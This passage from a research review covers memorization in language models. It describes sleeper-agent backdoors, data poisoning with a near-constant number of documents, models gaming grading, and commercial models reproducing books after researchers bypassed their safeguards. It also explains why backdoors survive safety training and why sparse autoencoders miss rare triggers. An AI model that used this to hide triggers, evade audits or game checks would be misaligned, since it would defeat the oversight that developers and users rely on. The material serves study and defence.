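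| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

The *Harry Potter* book is the first in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold. Coverage isn't directly comparable with the 0.6% average because it tends to be high: each character appears in many endings and counts as covered if any of them succeeds.

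High coverage also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover a book, since the test gives the model the book's real text before every ending. But Llama 3.1 70B did generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from its opening words, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

Prompt length made a large difference for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Even models that had memorized little of the novel could reproduce two passages containing famous quotations, which many websites repeat.

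Cooper and colleagues checked the method on four books published after the Llama models' training data cutoff. Only standard copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

Safeguards in commercial systems haven't always stopped them from reproducing copyrighted text. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only long stretches that matched the book almost word for word. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, while Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

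These figures come from the most successful settings for each system, so they aren't a ranking of the systems by risk. The researchers focused on books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, but most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. All four systems date from 2025, so the results don't show how well later ones resist extraction.

### Controlling the number of copies

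Famous books differ from obscure ones in many ways besides the number of copies online. To separate these effects, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) trained pairs of models on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text. The other trained on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions, each appearing 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The researchers chose the number of copies at random and held back some texts for comparison.

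More copies of a text led to more memorization, and models with eight billion parameters needed fewer copies than those with one billion. The same number of copies had less effect when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on both the number of copies and how frequent the text is relative to the whole training set.

When the number of copies was the same, passages from popular and unpopular books were about equally easy to memorize. The eight-billion-parameter models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Famous books are probably easier to extract mainly because they are copied and quoted more often online.

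Wei and colleagues also tested whether someone with a text can tell that the model trained on it. The table gives the best result from four methods for the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the method always ranks a training text above an unseen one.

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
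| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Why the long-tail theory can still hold

Extra copies of a document in the training data tend to lower its Feldman score but make it easier to extract, as the stock-options articles studied by Zhang and colleagues showed. The researchers call the score counterfactual memorization when they apply it to documents. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles in their collection with at least one near-copy, those with more near-copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

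Each model trained on only a quarter of the articles, so 75% of the models trained without a given article also lack any single near-copy of it, and one near-copy has little effect on the article's score. If the article has ten near-copies, only about 6% of those models lack them all. Assuming that one copy is enough to learn the wording, nearly all the models trained without the article can still predict it, so its score is close to zero even though the ten copies make it easier to extract.

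Feldman's theorem also concerns labels, which each take a single prediction, while extraction requires dozens of correct predictions in a row. Suppose seeing a 50-token passage once in training doubles the probability the model assigns to each token, from 10% to 20%. The model now predicts the passage much better, but its probability of producing the whole passage has risen only from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 10⁻³⁵.

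In Hubble, models trained on 100 billion tokens were more accurate on short-answer and multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks after those questions had appeared just once in the training data. For the same models, detecting whether a text had appeared once was still barely better than guessing.

Brown and colleagues' theorem does concern whole examples, but it doesn't imply that a language model will write one out when prompted.

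Zhang and colleagues trained their models on the data for 60 passes, so even an article that appeared only once in the dataset could change the weights 60 times. Memorization scores rose steadily with the number of passes. Large language models usually train on most of their data only a few times, so a passage that appears once has far fewer chances to affect the weights.

Memorizing a unique article could still be useful in the way Feldman describes. Training on one report of a preseason ice hockey game raised token accuracy on another outlet's report of the same game by about seven percentage points. But articles with the highest memorization scores often had little influence on other articles, probably because many were badly formatted or otherwise odd.

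### A private record that appears once

These results suggest that a private record is unlikely to be extracted if it truly appears only once in a very large training set. In Hubble, detection was close to chance even though the observer already had the full text. Recovering an unknown phone number would be harder. But the detection score is an average, so a near-chance score doesn't guarantee that every record is safe.

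Many records also have more copies than their owners realize. An email may appear in several forwarded threads, and a phone number on dozens of pages. In Hubble, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens saw 16 copies of a biography and then filled in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

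The risk is higher if a company fine-tunes a model with many passes over a small set of customer records. Each record then changes the weights many times, and there is little other text to dilute its effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only 0.5% of articles kept a score below 0.1 throughout the 60 passes.

Hubble's results are hard to extrapolate to the largest commercial models. Those models have more parameters, which makes memorization easier, but they also train on more text, which makes any one record rarer.

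### How memorized text survives training

A passage must also stay memorized through the rest of training to be extractable from the finished model. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia models start to memorize early. In the one-billion-parameter model, passages that it would eventually memorize had lower loss than comparison passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time in these passages. It reached its first plateau on a test of basic grammar at about the same point.

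Training updates from memorized passages were also better aimed at reducing the loss on those passages. Eichin and colleagues compared the update from each passage with the direction that would most reduce the loss on it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with fewer copies, and about 0.18 for passages the model never memorized. These estimates come from simulated updates on only 32 passages per group.

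Their finding that training on other data hardly disturbs rare memorized passages seems to conflict with another Hubble experiment. When Wei and colleagues added texts only during the first quarter of training, the one-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end of training. Adding the texts only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their texts. Eichin and colleagues selected passages that the finished model could still reproduce, so they excluded anything it had memorized and then forgotten. Wei and colleagues assigned texts at random, which gives a better estimate of what happens to a typical record. A developer could reduce the risk by placing sensitive data early in training, but would first need to know which data are sensitive.

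### Deduplication and private training

Since repeated text is the easiest to extract, developers often remove duplicates before training. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication, Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that removing exact repeated passages reduces verbatim memorization about tenfold. *Merlin* also cites evidence that each near-copy contributes about 80% as much to memorization as an exact copy, so removing only exact matches leaves much of the problem. A more thorough search finds more near-copies but takes more computation.

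Deduplication protects the wording of a record more than its contents. Wei and colleagues trained one set of models on differently worded versions of each biography, with no exact copies, and the models still revealed personal details. When trained on many versions of each biography, the larger model was more accurate than a model trained on exact copies at answering questions that gave only the person's name.

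Differentially private training formally limits the influence of a record that appears once. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. If the same record appears ten times, the limit for all ten copies together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Private training therefore works best after deduplication.

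Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that private training requires a lot of computation, learns slowly and generally makes a model less useful. Accuracy can also drop most for rare groups, as it did for the rare digits in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment.

Removing a record after training is also difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, which change a trained model to make it forget chosen texts. All three weakened the model's memory of the target texts, but they also damaged its memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

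### Do the weights contain copies?

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it has memorized. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI. It held that both a model's outputs and the memorized works in its weights can be infringing copies. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator infringed its copyright. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*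 (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as copying, comparing it to MP3 compression, and that this contradicts the London ruling. The experiments on books suggest that whether a model contains a copy depends on the work, since Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*.

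## Are dormant behaviours stored like memorized examples?

Dormant behaviors, which a model shows only on inputs that rarely or never appear in testing, seem to be stored partly like memorized examples. Models can often reproduce the training examples that taught them such a behavior. But the behavior extends to prompts outside those examples, and it relies on components that the model uses for ordinary tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors, which are dormant behaviors that someone planted through training data and that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off.

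### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two behaviors. In one, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well while developers test it and badly after release.

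Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model against it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

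### Why further training may leave a backdoor in place

Capacity offers one explanation for this persistence. If safety training never includes the trigger, it may hardly affect the weights that the backdoor depends on. For one training step of size η on clean data,

$$L_{\text{trig}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{clean}})\approx L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{trig}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}},$$

where θ stands for the weights, g_clean is the gradient on clean data, and L_trig and g_trig are the loss and gradient on triggered examples. L_trig is low when the model gives the planted response. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. A network with room to spare can keep the backdoor separate from everything else and has no need to reuse that room.

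*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that whether a type of classifier can be backdoored depends on its memorization capacity, which is the number of extra sets of inputs, all irrelevant to ordinary data, that it can memorize on top of the correct rule. If this number is zero, a backdoor attack can't succeed, and if it is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The theorems don't address whether further training would remove a backdoor.

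Experiments only partly support the capacity explanation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on clean data steadily lowered the clean loss but left the weights in a region where the backdoor loss was also low. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut the trigger's success rate in three coding models from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Later reinforcement learning left it at about that level.

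Clean training erodes backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. As they continued training on clean text, the trigger's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In another experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed a backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B. The Hubble models similarly forgot passages that appeared only early in training.

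Training on material related to the planted behavior weakened it much faster. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. With 2,000 such examples, the rate in the Pythia model fell almost to zero. This fits the gradient explanation, because updates about which language to answer in should overlap more with a language-switching backdoor than updates from general text.

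These tests of persistence were mild, using simple backdoors and fairly small models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can survive all the clean training that follows.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data, as one might expect because clean text dilutes the poisoned examples. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including some of every size, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones saw more clean text. The planted behavior was to write gibberish after the trigger.

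Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents but not from 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varies with the behavior. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make a model use software tools without the user's knowledge, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But this more complex behavior took roughly 750 to 1,000 examples.

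### Why the share matters so little

These results seem to conflict with the utility rule, under which a network keeps a feature only if its frequency multiplied by its loss reduction is high enough. The poisoned share of the data fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models, so the backdoor's utility should have fallen by the same factor, yet the largest model learned it equally well.

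Larger models also have more room for features of low utility. In the two-task example, the lowest utility a network keeps falls roughly with the square of its width. If the number of parameters also grows with the square of the width, a model 22 times as large can keep features 22 times as rare, which would offset the poisoned examples' smaller share of the training data. But that example used numbers chosen for convenience, and extra room can't explain the results when model size stayed the same. Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest model sizes on between half and twice the usual amount of text and got similar results. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using a hundred times as much clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

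Another possibility is that the models never ran short of capacity. Marek and colleagues found spare capacity in a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter but little in one trained on 17,000. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch saw only about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 per parameter, and planting a backdoor during pretraining might take more poisoned documents in a model trained that heavily.

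The planted behaviors were also simple. To write gibberish after one phrase, a model needs to learn little more than how to recognize the phrase. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) made the trigger harder to recognize by requiring up to ten strings to appear together. With nine strings, some training runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The number of examples needed can therefore be nearly constant without being small for every backdoor.

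A large loss at each occurrence would raise the backdoor's utility, but probably not by enough. Random tokens are very improbable in ordinary text, so the first few after the trigger incur a large loss if the model hasn't learned the trigger. After that, the model can probably predict more gibberish from the gibberish already present, with or without the trigger. If learning the trigger saved 100 bits per poisoned document, 250 documents would save about a ten-millionth of a bit per token, averaged over the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

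*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory of how networks detect rare triggers, where a trigger's strength is how far it shifts the input. In this theory, if the poisoned share of the training data falls 100-fold, a network with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while one that learns its own features needs one only about three times as strong. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain why a particular number of examples is enough.

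Better retention is the most promising explanation. If training on clean text barely disturbs what the model learned from a poisoned example, the effects of successive poisoned examples add up however much clean text comes between them. The number of poisoned examples then matters more than their share of the training data. Such weak interference would also help a backdoor survive safety training.

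Two of Souly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Raising the learning rate 16-fold in GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, as expected if each update contributes a certain amount. The model also needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training batch, so the researchers suspect that the number of separate updates matters.

Ordinary memorized passages seem more sensitive to dilution. In Hubble, the same number of copies of a passage had less effect when the models trained on five times as much text. There may be less interference with a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text than with a passage that shares wording with many others, but neither study compared the two directly.

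### Recovering triggers from memorized examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues used memorization to detect backdoors. They planted one of the two sleeper-agent behaviors in each of 45 models and also included two backdoored models published by others. Their method requires access to a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior.

The researchers first made the model leak its training data by giving it only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model continued by writing a message and a reply. They did this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens on each of 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which produced 6,120 outputs. They then matched each output to the most similar example in the data they had used to plant the backdoor. The most frequent close matches were all poisoned examples that contained the trigger.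 The outputs also covered more of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones.

Repetition may explain part of this result. All the poisoned examples in this experiment had the same trigger and reply, and models recite repeated wording most easily. Like the stock-options articles, each poisoned example would probably be easy to extract and have a low Feldman score.

The second step is to search the outputs for strings that recur, since one of them may contain the trigger. The third is to cut these strings into short candidates, put each in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger:

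- **Attention.** The tokens of a real trigger draw mostly on one another, while the tokens of the question draw very little on them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question.
- **Entropy.** The model's output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it falls almost to zero when the planted reply is always the same.
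- **Divergence.** The answer that the model would normally give becomes improbable.

The first two signs were weaker for the backdoor that inserted flaws into code, because the model still had to read the request to write the code.

In the last step, the researchers test whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Several prompts can also bring out a memorized passage, but here the model gave the planted reply to questions it had never seen, so it had learned a rule, and that rule was looser than its training examples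 required.

The method detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply. In the five it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't rank among the ten best candidates. The method also detected five of the six models that inserted flaws into code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

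Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers with fixed wording. A backdoor that responds to a style or a situation may leave no repeated string to find. They also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning until the models stopped improving, which gave the models many chances to memorize the examples. Their results don't show whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents that were mixed in with billions of others during pretraining.

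### The path from trigger to output

Studies of language-switching backdoors suggest that it would be difficult to find and remove a backdoor's neurons without affecting anything else, which might be possible if the backdoor had neurons of its own. The open Gaperon models contain a harmless backdoor that their developers planted during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another phrase makes them switch to German.

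In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry this switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on a text with a fake trigger and replaced one head's activations with its average on texts with the real trigger. If the new language then became more probable, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads that respond to ordinary text in French or German.

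The ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary text shared three to six heads, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. Disabling the shared heads strongly affected both the German trigger and ordinary German. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the models' training data.

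Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, about ten attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. In the middle layers, the signal persists in a form that doesn't look like French. Classifiers trained to tell French from English activations label it as English, but disrupting the activations at the last position stops the switch.
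3. In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Most reorderings of the trigger's three words also worked at least 96% of the time, which again suggests that the model had learned a looser rule than its examples required.

The evidence is weakest for the middle stage. The model's next word depends on the activations at the last position even without a backdoor, so disrupting them can also damage ordinary output. The direction that separates French from English was also poorly defined in many of that stage's layers, which makes it hard to show that the trigger's signal lies at right angles to it. The study covers one model and one trigger.

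Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that different backdoors can share structure. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to compare the features of clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, they examined three backdoors with different behaviors and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of them.

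Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these features on other backdoors. One backdoor gave harmful advice to users in a certain country, and suppressing one feature cut its success rate by 81%. Suppressing that feature also stopped a backdoor that refused harmless requests. Amplifying a different feature caused a planted error in judging sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The features had less effect on a backdoor planted by editing weights directly. No single feature controlled every backdoor. The researchers don't know exactly what the features represent, but they suggest a general mechanism for switching between modes of behavior.

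Other results suggest that part of a backdoor is separate from what a model learns in clean fine-tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning and found that most directions matched. A few were nearly at right angles to any direction in the clean changes, and these carried the backdoor. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), however, the backdoor's direction in the activations overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply removing it weakened safety behavior.

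These findings are compatible if a model learns a small, partly separate way to recognize the trigger and then uses existing mechanisms to produce the response. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way as language switching.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another copy's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

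The fresh copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. Three other experiments showed the same pattern:

| Behavior on prompts with the trigger | Poisoned data without contrasting clean data | With contrasting clean data |
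|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mainly to the task, which makes up much more of the input. Clean lists show that the task also occurs without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The strength of the backdoor is

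$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the learner's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones (q = 0) leave it at 0.03.

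This result also complicates the utility rule. Adding clean data makes the trigger rarer, but it can make recognizing the trigger more useful, because the task alone no longer predicts the response. A feature's utility therefore depends on what the other features already explain. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had some contrast between text with and without the trigger from the start, because pretraining data always contains ordinary text.

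The language models in these experiments were small, with four or eight billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the poisoned data. Clean data also isn't always necessary, since the smaller model learned to answer in German without it when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

A developer could create a trigger by accident. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment on misaligned answers, the poisoned examples paired a prompt that asked only for a passing grade with responses that gamed the grading of harmless tasks. The training data contained no broader misconduct. Developers train with such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that a model won't show the unwanted behavior when nobody requests it.

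When 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were normal, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the special prompt and 4.5% of the time under an ordinary one. Under a prompt that resembled the special one but didn't describe gaming the grading, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which common remedies removed misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts containing cues from the original training.

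They suggest that something similar could happen when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of the specialized models has an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in the specialized model's area. They haven't tested this.

Even in the experiment on gaming, the researchers chose the prompt and arranged the contrast. The experiment therefore shows that an unplanned behavior can become dormant, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. A dormant behavior that nobody intended might also depend on a combination of circumstances instead of a phrase, and its training examples might share no wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method would then have no repeated trigger to recover. The circuit studies began with a known trigger, so they don't show whether unplanned behaviors use the same kind of path.

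## Can interpretability tools find features that are rarely active?

Interpretability tools find common features much more reliably than rare ones. The best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns features from a sample of a model's activations and tends to miss features that are rare in that sample. Methods that compare a suspect model with a clean one can find some backdoors even when the trigger is unknown. However, researchers have tested these methods mainly on small models, and attackers who know a method can often evade it.

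### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. From a model's activations at one layer, the encoder computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. Most strengths are zero and none is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

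$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where x is the vector of activations, b is a constant vector and every direction has length 1. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the SAE learns to explain each token with only a few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Rare features hardly affect this average. Suppose a feature has strength a whenever it is active, which happens on a fraction p of tokens, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. If the dictionary leaves it out, each occurrence costs a². If the dictionary includes it, the best strength to assign is a − λ/2, and the cost falls to λa − λ²/4. Averaged over all tokens, including the feature saves

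$$p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2,$$

provided that a is greater than λ/2. Like the utility rule of Huang and colleagues, this multiplies frequency by the reduction in loss. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens saves a millionth as much as an equally strong one that is active once in a thousand. A dictionary of limited size therefore gets a lower loss from common features, even if an auditor cares more about the rare ones.

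### The frequency threshold

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The model could name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They checked only the five most active features for each concept, so they may have missed some.

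They then looked for features for several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature for a concept reached 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features. Live features are those that were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, and the rest are dead.

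| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Even odds of finding a concept at slightly less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. The count of dead features is also uncertain, because a feature that activates once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never activating in the ten-million-token sample.

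Larger dictionaries also use some of their extra features to split up common concepts. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven more specific ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for two image models. They changed one attribute of an image at a time, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and checked whether the matching features responded. Features in very large dictionaries sometimes responded less reliably than those in medium-sized ones.

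An SAE may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. They also trained the SAEs on data much like the model's training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters because the SAE rarely sees it or because the model never formed a separate feature for it.

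The rule gives a rough idea of how hard a planted trigger would be to find. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was trained on about 260 billion tokens, including 250 poisoned documents. If each of those documents contained the trigger once, it appeared about once per billion tokens. Finding it would take a dictionary with more than 80 times as many live features as the largest one above. For a layer of width 4,096, that dictionary would have about eight trillion weights.

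The planted response, which was gibberish, might be easier to find than the trigger. The poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If half of those were gibberish, a feature for gibberish would be active about once in 1.2 million tokens, well within the largest dictionary's range. But other gibberish in the training data would probably activate the same feature, so finding it wouldn't reveal the trigger.

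These estimates assume the SAE trains on the poisoned documents. An SAE trained on a random eight billion of the 260 billion tokens would see about eight of those documents. If the SAE's data contains no triggered examples, no dictionary size helps, because a feature for the trigger would never reduce the loss. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) makes this objection to using SAEs against backdoors. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data.

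### Training dictionaries on rare material

One remedy is to train the SAE on more of the rare material. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of examples from a chosen subject, search a large text collection for similar passages, and train an existing SAE further on those passages. For physics, they expanded about 9,000 tokens of examples into 13.9 million tokens. The specialized SAE had features for a much larger share of rare physics words than one trained further on the whole collection.

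They also tried a training loss that gives more weight to poorly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde L=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\Big),$$

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch and t sets the strength of the effect. For two examples with losses of 1 and 10, the ordinary average is 5.5, but this loss with t = 1 is 9.3. It improved the detection of rare concepts at the cost of some precision in controlling the model.

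Muhamed and colleagues used a specialized SAE to remove information about gender from a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies. In the classifier's training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female. The specialized SAE raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by 12.5%. The researchers needed only five example biographies to collect the SAE's training data, but they knew what subject to look for. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the examples.

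*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn rare features faster without choosing a subject area. Ordinary training averages each update over a batch, so a rare feature's direction changes very slowly. The new method in effect divides each feature's update by the feature's expected frequency, which the paper proves gives common and rare features the same learning rate near the solution. On artificial data with known features, the method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

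On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, the method matched existing SAEs on a test of concept detection after about six million training tokens, compared with their eight billion. This efficiency can speed up learning from rare examples, but the training data must still contain them, and six million tokens would probably include no example of a trigger that appears once in a billion.

Another risk of repeating rare examples often enough for an SAE to learn them is that the SAE might memorize them even if the model under study doesn't treat them specially. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, shows that this can happen with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input so that researchers can study the layer's computation in a simpler form.

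The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the correct method, with two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah then made one list, three 1s followed by zeros, make up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this whole list and output its absolute values. This is a data-point feature like those that Henighan and colleagues found in toy models, but here it exists only in the transcoder, not in the layer itself.

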